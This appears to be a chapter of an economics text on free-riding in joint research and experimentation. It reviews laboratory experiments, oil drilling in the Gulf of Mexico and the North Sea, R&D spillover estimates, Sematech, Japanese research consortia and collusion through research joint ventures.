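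Patents can cause other problems if only some firms have them. *Innovation and Strategic Network Formation* (2019) models firms that learn ideas by interacting with each other but risk giving away their own. Patent holders have no need for secrecy, so they interact a lot, but they pass on no ideas of their own that others can use. Firms without patents interact mostly with patent holders and earn much less than if nobody had a patent. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, every successful firm gets a patent, and the payment copiers make is low enough that copying is still worthwhile.

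### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What firms or a court must be able to see | What someone must enforce | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | Each other's results | Nothing | Slightly past the lone firm's cut-off, or no further if one success is proof |
| Threats | Each other's effort and results, at short intervals | Nothing, if rivals are ready to stop | Joint optimum if news is gradual or successes are weak evidence, otherwise part of the way |
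| Dividing the reward | Who made the discovery, or each firm's effort at that moment | A payment between winner and loser | Joint optimum if firms are equally good at research |
| Payment for copying | Who succeeded first and who copied | A patent, licence or court award | Joint optimum if the payment is in the right range |

Firms can use threats without a court, but they have to watch each other closely, because if effort is hidden, nobody knows whom to punish. Wu's contract still works when effort is hidden. The contract and the payment for copying require much less information than threats, but someone has to enforce them.

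Drug companies testing the same target may need a contract or a well-designed patent to continue past the point where a firm working alone would stop. If one clear success would settle whether the target works, encouragement has no effect and threats can't make the companies continue past that point.

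## Do people and firms hold back when they can learn from others?

A company that does little research on a project may be waiting for its rival's results, or it may think the project won't work. Company records rarely show which. Economists can tell these reasons apart in laboratory experiments, where they set the odds and see every result, so they can work out what each player should believe at any moment.

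### A two-minute version of the problem

Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, had 100 students in Sydney play Keller and colleagues' game in pairs or groups of three. The safe project paid 10 points a second. The risky project had a 50% chance of being good. A good one paid 2,500 points once every 100 seconds on average, or 25 points a second, and a bad one paid nothing. Players could switch projects at any time and saw each other's choices and earnings. The game ended at a random moment, after two minutes on average, which gave players the same reason to hurry as a discount rate would.

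In half the groups, the members' risky projects were either all good or all bad, so players could learn about their own project from each other's results. In the other half, the computer decided separately whether each player's project was good or bad, so a partner's results were no help. Hoelzemann and Klein used the same random draws for both halves, so luck in the draws can't explain a difference between them.

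Before the first success, players in pairs with a shared project spent 59% of their time on it, compared with 82% for pairs with separate projects. This gap alone doesn't prove free-riding, because two players who try a shared project without success become pessimistic twice as fast as one. A lone player should stop when their belief in the project falls to 0.23, which takes two minutes of failure, or one minute for a pair working together. Given the random draws, players who never slacked before that point would have spent 61% of their time on the risky project. Comparing what players did at the same belief is a better test of free-riding.

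| | Pairs, shared project | Pairs, separate projects | Threes, shared project | Threes, separate projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the risky project at high beliefs | 68% | 90% | 63% | 93% |
| Time on the risky project in the free-riding range | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Time with exactly one player on the risky project | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| How often players followed a cut-off rule | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |
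| Switches per player in each game | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

The free-riding range runs from 0.23 to about 0.35. In this range, a lone player should keep trying the risky project, but in every Markov perfect equilibrium at least one member of the group waits. Players with a shared project spent 27 percentage points less of their time on it in this range than players with separate projects.

The first row of the table complicates this result because players with a shared project also held back at beliefs above about 0.37, where the risky project is the best choice whatever the partner does. In pairs, the gap was 22 points at high beliefs and 27 in the free-riding range, a small but statistically significant difference. In groups of three, it was 30 points at high beliefs and 27 in the free-riding range, so players held back no more where the theory predicts it than where it doesn't. Hoelzemann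 and Klein suggest that players may have meant to cut back later and misjudged the moment. Players may also have found it harder to keep track of a partner's results as well as their own.

The evidence of turn-taking is clearer. Players with a shared project switched about three or four times as often as the others, and in pairs, exactly one player was on the risky project for most of the time before a success. This resembles the equilibria in which undivided teams swap roles more than the equilibrium with threats, in which everyone works until the lone player's cut-off and then stops. The plan with threats is simpler and gives slightly higher payoffs, and Hörner and colleagues note that the experiment doesn't explain why the players didn't follow it.

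One possible reason is that the gain was small. By Hoelzemann and Klein's calculations, a player in a pair could expect to earn about 10 Australian cents more from that plan than from taking turns. Even the joint optimum was worth only 94 cents more than playing alone, in a game worth about $17.

The players used the free information. Players with a shared project earned 20% more in pairs and 45% more in threes than players with separate projects. Eye-tracking also showed that players in pairs looked at their partner's results much more often when those results were informative.

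### Who goes first when the players differ

Boyce and colleagues gave players different safe incomes to remove the question of whose turn it was to experiment. In their 2009 working paper, 52 students played 20 rounds of two periods each. The risky option was three draws from an urn with an unknown share of red balls, and each red ball drawn paid $5. The safe option paid $4, $8 or $12, and each player knew the other's amount.

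The best choice for a player with $8 depends on the partner, who always had either $4 or $12. Without any information, the three draws are worth $7.50 on average, so trying them costs the $8 player 50 cents. A partner with $12 will take the safe option, so the $8 player can learn about the urn only by trying it. That information is worth $1.25 in the second period, so the player should go first. A partner with $4 will try the urn anyway, and three more draws would add only 14 cents' worth of information, so the $8 player should wait.

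| Player's safe income | Partner's safe income | Should try the urn first | Did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $8 | Always | 95% |
| $8 | $12 | Always | 47% |
| $8 | $4 | Never | 22% |
| $12 | $8 | Never | 2% |

The two middle rows contain the evidence for free-riding. Players with the same safe income tried the urn about half as often when they could expect a partner to do it for them. But when nobody else would go first, they did so much less often than they should have. Boyce and colleagues conclude that players undervalued information but acted strategically on the value they gave it. The mistakes were cheap, since failing to go first cost an average of 75 cents in a round that had a one in twenty chance of being the one that counted for pay.

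In the published version of *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab* (2016), Boyce, Bruner and McKee attribute the shortage of experimentation to errors and rather pessimistic starting beliefs, not to a dislike of risk. The students never learned the odds of drawing a good urn, so they had to guess. Hoelzemann and Klein avoided this problem by announcing that the chance was 50%.

In Hudja's *Essays on Experimental Economics and Innovation*, single players with nobody to learn from also commonly stopped exploring the same kind of risky project earlier than theory predicts. Likely reasons include risk aversion and a reluctance to change one's beliefs. Measuring free-riding therefore requires comparing people who can learn from others with people who can't, or who have less to learn, rather than comparing people's behavior with the theoretical prediction.

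### Partners who share the prize

In the games so far, players kept their own earnings. Brütt (2025), in *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, studied pairs in which either partner's success pays both, as in the model of Bonatti and Hörner. This should make free-riding worse, because a partner's work provides money as well as information.

The 384 students, recruited through the University of Amsterdam's laboratory, played 30 rounds and changed partners between rounds. Each round had two stages, and in each stage a student chose an effort between 0 and 100%. Full effort cost €2 and half effort cost €0.50. The project was good with probability 1/2. If it was good, the chance of success in a stage equalled the average of the two partners' efforts, and a success paid each partner €13. The table gives the results for partners on the same project.

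| | First stage, theory | First stage, students | Second stage, theory | Second stage, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner sees effort | 10% | 71% | 77% | 27% |
| Partner doesn't see effort | 34% | 61% | 65% | 34% |
| Joint optimum | 100% | | 0% | |

In Bonatti and Hörner's model, partners hold back at first when their effort is visible, so as not to discourage each other. The students instead worked slightly harder when their effort was visible, although the difference was borderline statistically significant.

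Students in the visible treatment understood the game. After a first stage of hard work without success, they became more pessimistic and expected their partners to do the same and work less afterwards. They still worked hard at the start. Brütt's explanation is that people who can see each other's effort try to set an example, which creates a norm of working hard. Short-sightedness probably also plays a part, since a student who ignored the second stage would have chosen an effort of 81%.

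Brütt concludes that teams largely overcome free-riding, but this is true mainly of the first stage. At the average efforts in the first row, a good project succeeds with probability 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.27 = 79%. The theoretical efforts give the same probability (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.77), while the joint optimum gives 100%. The students worked early and then gave up too soon. Two real companies would gain from the early start, since delay accounts for most of the loss in the model of Keller and colleagues. There is no such gain in Brütt's game, where a late success is worth as much as an early one.

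Other evidence suggests that groups sometimes do more than the theory predicts. Brütt describes an experiment by Kwon (2020) in which groups kept experimenting at more pessimistic beliefs than predicted, and so produced more information than individuals. The Sydney students each earned their own money, so they are probably a better model of competing firms than Brütt's pairs, who are probably more like partners in a joint venture.

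### Research budgets in the classroom

*Cooperation in the Classroom* (Goeree and Hinloopen, 2005) turns Kamien and colleagues' model of research joint ventures into a teaching exercise. Two students sell the same product at a price of 40 minus the total number of units they sell. Each first decides how much to spend on research, and a total of S units of research lowers the unit cost by √S. In one version, each seller benefits only from their own research. In another, all research benefits both sellers, but they set their budgets separately. In a third, they share all research and agree on their budgets face to face.

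As in the earlier example with the same technology, the sellers should spend least if they share everything but set their budgets separately, and agreeing on budgets should raise their spending. Students at a summer school on competition policy did spend much more when they set budgets jointly. Those who cut their spending in the later rounds typically said they were responding to a rival who spent little or trying to free-ride on one who spent more.

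This is weak evidence that cooperation solves the problem in practice. The sellers could not break an agreement, because an assistant collected their decision sheets on the spot. The exercise shows that students can find a better plan when allowed to talk, but it doesn't test whether they would stick to it. It also gives some support to Hinloopen's warning about price-fixing. In some classroom markets the sellers quietly restricted their output, and they typically sold much more once the teacher announced the last round.

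### How far student games can be trusted

The main strength of these experiments is that they assign at random who can learn from whom. Companies choose their own projects, so those with a rival on the same project may differ from other companies in many ways. In Sydney, the only systematic difference between groups with a shared project and the others was whether a partner's results were informative. This is good evidence that being able to learn from a partner's results makes people do less themselves.

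Inexperience doesn't seem to explain the results, at least within a session of an hour or two. Hoelzemann and Klein found no change over their six games, and Brütt's results are the same in the last 15 rounds as overall.

The size of the effect may be different for companies. A company may lose millions of dollars by waiting too long, whereas a student in these games loses less than a dollar. Companies also have weeks to calculate and committees to debate the decision. These differences could make them free-ride more, because they understand the incentive better, or less, because they see how much they could lose by waiting. The students couldn't sign a licence, take a competitor's customers or hire its scientists. They also knew that their projects were identical, which rivals in an industry can only suspect.

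### Waiting for a neighbour's oil well

Economists have studied waiting most closely in oil exploration, because maps show who could learn from whom. If one company finds oil, the geology makes oil more likely next door, so the learning externality is large. The payoff externality is usually small, because one company's find has little effect on the price its neighbour gets.

In *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, Hendricks and Porter (1996) studied US government leases in the Gulf of Mexico sold between 1954 and 1980. Wildcat tracts lie in areas where nobody has drilled before. A neighbour's well could be very informative because revenues varied widely even among tracts that produced oil or gas. A tract one standard deviation above the typical one earned about four and a half times as much.

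Hendricks and Porter modelled the decision to drill as a war of attrition over who pays for the first well. For each year of a lease, they calculated how likely a company was to start drilling if it hadn't already, and found that this probability rose sharply when the lease was about to expire. They also found that models in which companies decide separately fit the data better than models in which neighbours plan together.

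A rush to drill at the end of a lease does not prove free-riding. A company without neighbours might also put off an expensive well, for instance in the hope of a higher oil price, and then have to hurry as its lease ran out. The comparison with cooperative models is more informative, because companies that planned together would have no reason to wait for others to go first. If waiting for neighbours is part of the explanation, the expiry date works like the deadline in Bonatti and Hörner's model.

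Companies can also have a reason to drill first rather than wait. Lin (2019), in *Do Firms Interact Strategically?*, points out that neighbouring companies may be drawing from the same reservoir, so oil extracted by one is no longer there for the other (a negative payoff externality). Where companies have both incentives, the delay in the data understates how much they would like to wait for each other's results.

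### What waiting cost in the North Sea

Hodgson (2024), in *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*, estimates how much it cost when oil companies waited to learn from each other's wells. The data cover every exploration well in the northern part of the British North Sea from 1964 to 1990, and give the location and operator of each well and whether it struck oil. The government divided the sea into blocks of about 22 by 18 kilometres and licensed them to companies. A company could keep its well data confidential for about five years.

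Hodgson built a model in which companies update their beliefs about every block after each well they hear about, giving more weight to nearby wells. In each period, a company weighs drilling now against waiting for news from others. The model fits the drilling record best if companies learned the results of a rival's well 64% of the time, despite the confidentiality rule. Hodgson then simulated drilling under other conditions.

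| Change in the simulation | Gain in industry surplus |
|---|---|
| No incentive to wait for rivals' results | 52% |
| Companies see all of each other's results, with the incentive to wait unchanged | 24% |
| No confidentiality period | 28% |
| Each company's blocks lie next to each other | 4% |

Without the incentive to wait, companies would have explored about a year and a half earlier and drilled more wells in total. Rivals in the model of Keller and colleagues likewise research too slowly and too little.

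The third row is more surprising. Publishing every result immediately does make waiting more attractive, but it also stops companies from drilling in places that others already know to be empty, and in the simulations this benefit is larger. A confidentiality period of 7.5 years would also have been better than the actual five, because it discourages waiting. Regulators should therefore be cautious about small changes to such rules, since a slightly shorter period could make things worse even if abolishing it would help.

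These figures depend on the model, because there are no data on a North Sea in which companies didn't wait. Another explanation for the drilling pattern is that companies responded to the same shocks. Drilling took off after oil prices jumped in 1973, and companies that all respond to the same price can look as if they are following each other. Location helps distinguish the two explanations, since a higher price makes every block more attractive, while a well mainly provides information about the blocks around it. Hodgson also finds that companies were more likely to drill a block if they operated other blocks nearby. That fits the theory, because such a company keeps more of the benefit of what its own wells reveal. It could also mean that companies collected blocks in areas they already thought were promising.

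The model also treats the company that operates a block as the only decision-maker, although several companies often shared a licence. Shared ownership could weaken free-riding, since partners would have some interest in each other's wells. But Hodgson found that drilling was no more likely when nearby blocks had the same minority owners.

Learning about technology is closer to ordinary research than learning where oil lies, and the evidence on it is mixed. Hodgson cites Steck (2018), who found significant free-riding among companies that were learning which mix of inputs works best in fracking. But Covert (2015) found that oil companies didn't actively experiment with those inputs. If companies undervalue what they could learn, as the students in Boyce and colleagues' study did, they will experiment too little even when they have no rivals to learn from.

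### Learning without waiting in drug research

Drug companies also react to each other's results. Krieger found that they became more likely to drop a project when a competitor abandoned a similar drug, and common shocks don't seem to explain this.

These reactions show that companies learn from their rivals, but not that they do less research of their own in order to learn. A company that drops its project when a rival fails has already started its own trial, so it hasn't waited. To find free-riding, one would have to check whether companies postpone starting trials when a rival with a similar drug is about to report results. Even then, a company might postpone a trial because it expects to lose the market to that rival, and the data would look the same.

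The difference between oil and drugs fits the theory. Free information from rivals is valuable in both industries, but waiting for it is much more harmful in drugs. An oil company that waits for its neighbour's well usually still has its own tract and can sell its oil at the same price, while a drug company that waits for a rival's trial may lose patients and patents to that rival. Two industries are a small sample, and they differ in many other ways, such as the government deadlines for drilling.

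## What do spillover estimates and research joint ventures show?

Agreements on research budgets tend to raise research only if one firm's research on balance benefits the others, so it matters for policy whether most industries are more like oil exploration or more like drug research. Economists have studied this question using several decades of data on many American companies and the record of joint ventures.

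### Telling know-how from lost customers

A close competitor's research often helps and hurts a firm at the same time, and the data show only the net effect. To separate the two effects, *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) uses companies that have similar technology but sell in different markets, or the reverse. For example, a maker of jet engines and a maker of power-station turbines can learn from each other without competing, while two drug companies with unrelated methods can compete for the same patients.

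They used companies' patents to measure how close they are in technology, and the markets they sell in to measure how close they are in product markets. The usual measure of closeness in technology, which Adam Jaffe introduced in 1986, compares how two companies' patents are spread across fields. Suppose one company has 30 patents in chips and 40 in software, and another has 40 in chips and 30 in software. Multiplying the two companies' patent counts in each field and adding the results gives 30 × 40 + 40 × 30 = 2,400. Dividing by the size of each portfolio (the square root of 30² + 40², or 50) gives 2,400/(50 × 50) = 0.96. If the second company had patents only in chips, the measure would be 0.6, and if only in textiles, 0.

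For each company, one can then calculate two weighted sums of other companies' research, one giving more weight to companies with similar technology and the other to companies in similar product markets. More research by companies with similar technology should make a company more productive and more valuable. More research by competitors should lower its stock market value, because investors expect it to lose customers, but should not make it less productive.

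Neighbours' research could also rise together because their field has become more promising. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which make research cheaper for some companies for reasons unrelated to their field's prospects.

"Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry" (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) finds that a company's research helps others working on similar technology and takes business from its competitors, and that the first effect is clearly larger. It puts the social return to research at about 55% and the private return at about 21%. Roughly, an extra dollar of research raises the economy's yearly output by 55 cents and the company's own by 21 cents, some of which it takes from competitors. Smaller firms have lower social returns because they tend to work in technical niches, where fewer others can use their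 results.

*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) extended the data to 2015 and found spillovers about as large as in the mid-1980s. The social return had risen from about three times the private return to about four. The finding that the social return exceeds the private return is more secure than the exact numbers. *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (Innovation Growth Lab, 2026) reports little consensus on how large the benefits of research are or how to measure spillovers.

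### What a lost sale costs

Economists disagree partly because they can't directly observe how much business a company's research takes from its competitors. Bloom and colleagues measured it as half the fall in the competitors' market value.

To see where the half comes from, suppose a company sells 30 units and earns $30 on each, or $900 in total. A competitor's new process then takes one sale from it and lowers the price by $1, so it earns $29 on each of 29 units, or $841. Of the $59 it loses, $30 is the profit on the lost sale, and the other $29 goes to its customers through the lower price. The split is always about half and half if firms sell the same product, compete as in the Cournot model, and face a straight-line demand curve.

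Bloom and colleagues count the sales that rivals lose as part of the innovator's private return, and as neutral for the economy because the innovator makes those sales instead. Okumura (2026), in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation*, disputes both claims.

When firms have different markups, sales that one firm loses to another can change the economy's total output. Suppose a worker costs $100 a day and produces goods that sell for $150 at a large company and $120 at a small one. If the small company's innovation lets it hire the worker away from the large one, the economy loses $30 of output a day. If the large company innovates and hires the worker from the small one, the economy gains $30 a day.

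The innovator also doesn't profit much from the extra sales. A company that is already selling the most profitable amount gains nothing from one more sale, because it has to cut its price to win that sale and loses as much on its other sales as it earns on the new one. A better process is therefore worth mainly what it saves on the units the company already sells. Counting the sales it takes from competitors overstates its reward.

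Okumura applies this to a model of the American economy in 2015, keeping the spillover estimates of Bloom and colleagues. For companies that patent, the social return is 6.24 times the private return. The older way of counting gives 2.62 in the same model, close to the original ratio of 55 to 21. The new ratio is higher mainly because the private return is smaller. In the typical case, competitors' lost sales account for 76% of their lost profit, rather than half.

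The choice of method makes a large difference to policy. In the simplest version of Okumura's formula, the subsidy that would make a company do the right amount of research, as a share of the research cost, is one minus the ratio of the private return to the social return. That is 62% with the older estimate of the ratio and 84% with the new one, if the ratio doesn't change as research expands.

Okumura also finds that, with spillovers, almost all research by patenting firms is worth its cost to society. Without spillovers, more than 90% of the research by firms with less than 5% of their market would cost society more than it returns, because these firms draw workers from companies with higher markups.

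### Good for the economy but bad for the rival

The social return to research includes gains to customers and to many firms, most of which aren't competitors. A social return well above the private return therefore does not show that one rival gains from another's research.

The model of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin shows that a firm's research can raise other companies' total output even when it lowers a direct rival's. Suppose 30% of the firm's research leaks to every company that uses the same technology, and the slope of the demand curve, b, is 1. One more unit of research raises the output of a company in a different market by 0.15 units, because that company's production costs fall and it loses no customers. It lowers the output of a direct rival with the same product by 0.13 units. If there are three companies in different markets for every direct rival, these four together produce 0.32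 units more. The average effect is positive, but two direct rivals who set their research budgets together would do less research than if they set them separately.

The rival's loss is also larger than the loss to society. In the example of the company whose profit fell by $59, society loses at most the $30 from the lost sale, because customers gain the other $29. Partners in a research cartel would count the whole $59 as a reason to do less research. So a government could be right both to subsidise an industry's research and to stop its firms from planning that research together.

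Common ownership, where investors own shares in several companies, can act as a weak form of cooperation. Evidence on it comes closer to testing what happens between particular firms. In *Innovation*, Antón, Ederer and colleagues find that the link between common ownership and innovation varies greatly, and even changes sign, depending on how close the companies are in technology and in product markets. The pattern remains when they use only the change in ownership that followed the fund manager BlackRock's purchase of a competitor, BGI.

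Rivals' use of a company's results may also affect what kind of research it does. Both the company's own inventors and its competitors can build on a scientific discovery. American companies' patents have increasingly cited science done in corporate laboratories, and citations by rivals have grown faster than companies' citations of their own science. Over the same years, companies have moved away from scientific research towards developing products. They may be cutting back on work that mostly helps competitors, but other causes, such as growing reliance on universities, could also explain the shift.

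### What Sematech's members stopped doing

Economists can study cooperation more directly in joint ventures by comparing what members do before and after they join. The best-known case is Sematech, a research consortium that 14 American chip makers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, set up in 1987 to catch up with Japanese competitors. It spent about $200 million a year on production technology, and the Department of Defense paid nearly half.

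Each member had to contribute 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. Irwin and Klenow (1996) point out in *High-tech R&D subsidies* that without the minimum, members could have paid almost nothing and used what the others paid for. Members could still spend as much or as little as they liked on their own research.

Irwin and Klenow describe two purposes Sematech could have served. Its members might have used it to commit themselves to research that leaks easily to rivals and that no firm would fund alone, in which case their research spending should have risen. Or they might have used it to avoid duplicating each other's work, in which case they could have learned as much while spending less. Only the first purpose justifies a subsidy, since firms don't need public money to cut their costs.

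Irwin and Klenow compared members with other American chip companies from 1970 to 1993, using data on 71 companies. Research spending as a share of sales changed as follows:

| | Before 1988 | From 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Sematech members | 10.5% | 11.4% |
| Other companies | 7.4% | 11.3% |

Members' research spending as a share of sales rose by 0.9 percentage points, while the other companies' rose by 3.9. Part of that gap may reflect new, research-heavy companies entering the industry. Irwin and Klenow therefore controlled for lasting differences between companies, their ages, industry-wide changes in each year and each company's spending in the previous year. With these controls, members spent 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales less on research than otherwise expected. At the industry's 1991 sales, that is about $300 million a year, or 9% of the research spending of all the companies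 in the sample.

The sample contained only six of the 14 members. Since each paid Sematech at most $15 million a year, the six paid at most $90 million. If their total spending fell by $300 million including these fees, they cut their own research by $300 million to $390 million. Each dollar of Sematech's budget would then have replaced $1.50 to $1.95 of separate research. That is plausible if several companies had been running the same tests on the same equipment.

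### Less duplication or more free-riding?

Irwin and Klenow conclude that members spent less mainly because they avoided duplication, but free-riding would also lower spending. A member loses nothing by cancelling a test that Sematech has already run, but if it cancels a project in the hope that another member will do the work, everyone may end up knowing less. Sematech could have encouraged free-riding, because about 220 engineers from member companies worked at its site in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months each, and members probably learned more about each other's work as a result. In the model of Kamien and colleagues, firms that share results but set their own budgets spend less because they free-ride on each other's research.

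The results members achieved with the money would help to settle the question. Their labour productivity grew by 13.1% a year from 1988, compared with 9.6% before, while growth at other companies slipped from 9.2% to 8.9%. This doesn't look like free-riding among the members. But productivity at individual companies fluctuates so much that estimates of the effect of membership range from −0.4 to +5.8 percentage points, and most are smaller than their margins of error.

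The evidence on profits is no clearer. Members' gross return on sales rose by 5 to 7 percentage points relative to other companies, several times what they could have saved on research, so something else must have helped them. Irwin and Klenow mention a weaker dollar, a trade agreement with Japan, and the shift from memory chips to microprocessors, which probably favoured some members more than other companies.

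Comparing members with non-members also has a basic weakness, because companies chose whether to join. Larger companies were more likely to join, partly because the fee was a smaller burden for them. A company that expected to need less research of its own might also have found Sematech more attractive. Irwin and Klenow tried to correct for this by using company size to predict membership, but the prediction was too weak to help. Sematech may also have changed what non-members spent, which the comparison would wrongly count as an effect on members.

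The National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited* calls the effect on spending small and only marginally significant. That understates the significance of the main estimates, which are 2.6 to 3.8 standard errors from zero. But the true uncertainty is probably larger than those standard errors imply, because the data contain only 32 yearly observations of members after Sematech began, from six companies whose spending is similar from one year to the next.

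### Which consortia worked best in Japan

Finding out when cooperation works requires studying more than one consortium. Branstetter and Sakakibara, in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), studied about 145 consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992. They counted members' patents in each consortium's technologies before, during and after the project, and compared them with patents by other research-intensive Japanese companies in the same technologies.

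Branstetter and Sakakibara measure something different from the Sematech study. They control for companies' research spending and test whether members got more patents from a given amount of research. A positive result means that cooperation made research more productive. It doesn't show whether members spent more or less than they would have as competitors, so it can't show whether they stopped free-riding.

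The first estimates show a large effect, but they are hard to believe. In the year a consortium began, its members patented about 63% more than comparable companies, after adjusting for their earlier patents. The joint research could hardly have produced so many patents so soon. More likely, the government chose companies that were already doing well, or companies joined when they were about to expand in a field.

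In the strictest comparison, which allows for lasting differences between companies in each consortium, the gain shrinks to about 5%, which is modest but persistent. This comparison uses patents granted in the United States, which Japanese companies tended to seek only for their more promising ideas.

The timing of the patents may reflect opportunism. Members' lead over other companies in patenting shrank four to eight years after the start, when most consortia were ending, and then grew again. Many consortia had to own any patent that came directly from the joint work, so a company could gain by keeping a discovery quiet until the project ended. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that many did so. Companies may instead have needed a few years to build on what they had learned.

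Their main contribution is to compare consortia with each other. They measured closeness in technology with Jaffe's formula and closeness in products by how often members met in 591 narrowly defined markets. Two companies can have different scores for product closeness to each other. If a company sells only one product and competes in that market with a company that sells 100, the smaller company's score is 1 and the larger company's is 0.01. The larger company is a serious threat to the smaller one but faces little threat from it.

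Consortia produced more patents when their members had more similar technologies and so had more to learn from each other. They produced fewer when members competed more closely, though this result is weaker. Consortia that concentrated on basic research did best, perhaps because basic results are further from any product, so members have less reason to fear helping a competitor. All three patterns fit the theory that cooperation works best when the technical spillover is large and the loss of business is small.

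Because the same company often belonged to several consortia, Branstetter and Sakakibara could check whether it did better in those whose members had more similar technology. This removes one form of selection, since a company's general ability can't explain why it did better in one consortium than in another. But companies might still have sent their best researchers to the consortia they thought most promising.

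Japan was also a favourable setting for research consortia. The government paid part of the cost, pressed members to share everything, and often brought together companies that didn't sell competing products. Results from these consortia are therefore weak evidence of what two direct rivals would do if they ran a laboratory together.

### Partners of the same size

American companies choose their own partners, which can limit cooperation. In *Strategic Choice of Partners*, Röller, Siebert and Tombak (2000) used records of joint ventures that firms had registered with the US government and found that two firms were more likely to form a venture if they were similar in size.

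They explain this by extending the model of Kamien and colleagues to firms with different costs. Suppose the price starts at $200 and falls by $1 for each thousand units sold. The leader has a unit cost of $80 and the laggard $110, so they sell 50,000 and 20,000 units and earn $2.5 million and $0.4 million. If the leader shares a result that takes $10 off the laggard's unit cost, the laggard earns $311,000 more and the leader earns $322,000 less, so no payment from the laggard could make the deal worthwhile for both. If both firms had a unit cost of $95, the same help would raise the receiver's profit by $511,000 and lower the giver's by $222,000, so the two could agree on a price.

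Large firms may leave smaller rivals out of joint research to keep their lead, even when sharing would lower prices. But similar firms might also work together because they have similar needs or can bear similar costs, so their partnerships alone don't prove that they mean to exclude anyone.

Röller and colleagues also found that ventures with many members, and ventures between firms of equal size, spend more on research per firm. This is the opposite of the Sematech result. If cooperation mainly avoided duplication, we would expect larger ventures to spend less per firm. However, firms that plan to do a lot of research may be the ones that look for many partners.

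### A meeting place for price-fixing

Hinloopen's warning that joint research can help firms fix prices is hard to test because firms hide price-fixing. Sovinsky (2021) looked for indirect evidence in a change in American policy in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*

In 1993, the Department of Justice gave price-fixers a stronger reason to confess. The first company to come forward would automatically escape prosecution if no investigation had begun, and so would its directors and employees. From 1994, individuals could also apply for leniency on their own. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Conspiracies became riskier for everyone involved because any member might confess first.

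The new policy didn't change what companies could learn from joint research, so if they joined ventures only for the research, it should not have affected how many joined. If some joined partly because meetings about research made it easier to agree on prices, fewer should have joined afterwards.

Sovinsky estimated how likely companies were to join ventures that others formed between 1986 and 2001, controlling for their research spending and other characteristics. After the change, the probability of joining fell by an average of 41% for computer and semiconductor manufacturers, 34% for telecommunications companies and 33% for oil refiners.

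These figures vary with how one defines the market in which companies compete. The estimated falls range from 21% to 90% for computers and semiconductors, from 20% to 94% for telecommunications and from 24% to 54% for refining. In an earlier version with the same title, Sovinsky and Helland (2019) reported falls of 33%, 34% and 27% for the three industries. All the estimates are negative, so their direction is more reliable than their size.

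Because the policy changed for everyone at about the same time, anything else that made joint ventures less attractive in the mid-1990s would look like an effect of the policy. Sovinsky accepts that there may have been other reasons for the fall in new ventures. A larger fall where members had more to gain from price-fixing would be stronger evidence of it, so Sovinsky's estimates take into account how much of the market each venture's members control.

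Duso and colleagues (2014), whose work Sovinsky describes, found that companies competing in the same market lost market share on average after joining a research joint venture together. This would happen if members had agreed to hold back their sales, but also if they had joined because they were already in decline.

Even if these results are right, members may still have gained from the research. After the 41% fall, the probability of joining was still 59% of its original level, which the prospect of price-fixing can't explain if the new policy ended it. The companies that stopped joining may also have valued the research. A venture might cost a company $4 million to join and be worth $3 million for its research and $2 million for its help in fixing prices. The company would stop joining such ventures once price-fixing became too risky, and the research would be lost.

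Price-fixing can even accompany more research. When spillovers are large, the merged firm in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model does more research than a research cartel but sells less. A venture that produces good research may therefore still be bad for customers.

### How competition law treats joint research

Lawmakers have generally been lenient toward research joint ventures. The Sherman Act of 1890 makes it illegal for American firms to agree on prices or restrict output together. In the early 1980s, many American policymakers believed that Japanese companies gained an advantage by cooperating on research, and Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984. If someone sues firms that have registered a joint venture with the government, the court must weigh the venture's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it outright, an approach lawyers call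 the rule of reason. Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993.

By 2000, the European Union similarly had a block exemption for joint research, which exempted a whole class of agreements from its ban on restricting competition. It was revising the exemption at the time.

In 1985, the Department of Justice said that joint research would rarely cause concern, and only when a venture included so many firms that too few were left to compete with it in research. Röller and colleagues worry about the opposite case, where leading firms form a small group and leave weaker rivals out. The Japanese evidence suggests that it also matters how closely the members compete with each other. Two direct rivals might cause more harm by agreeing to do less research than a dozen companies in different markets would by sharing a laboratory.
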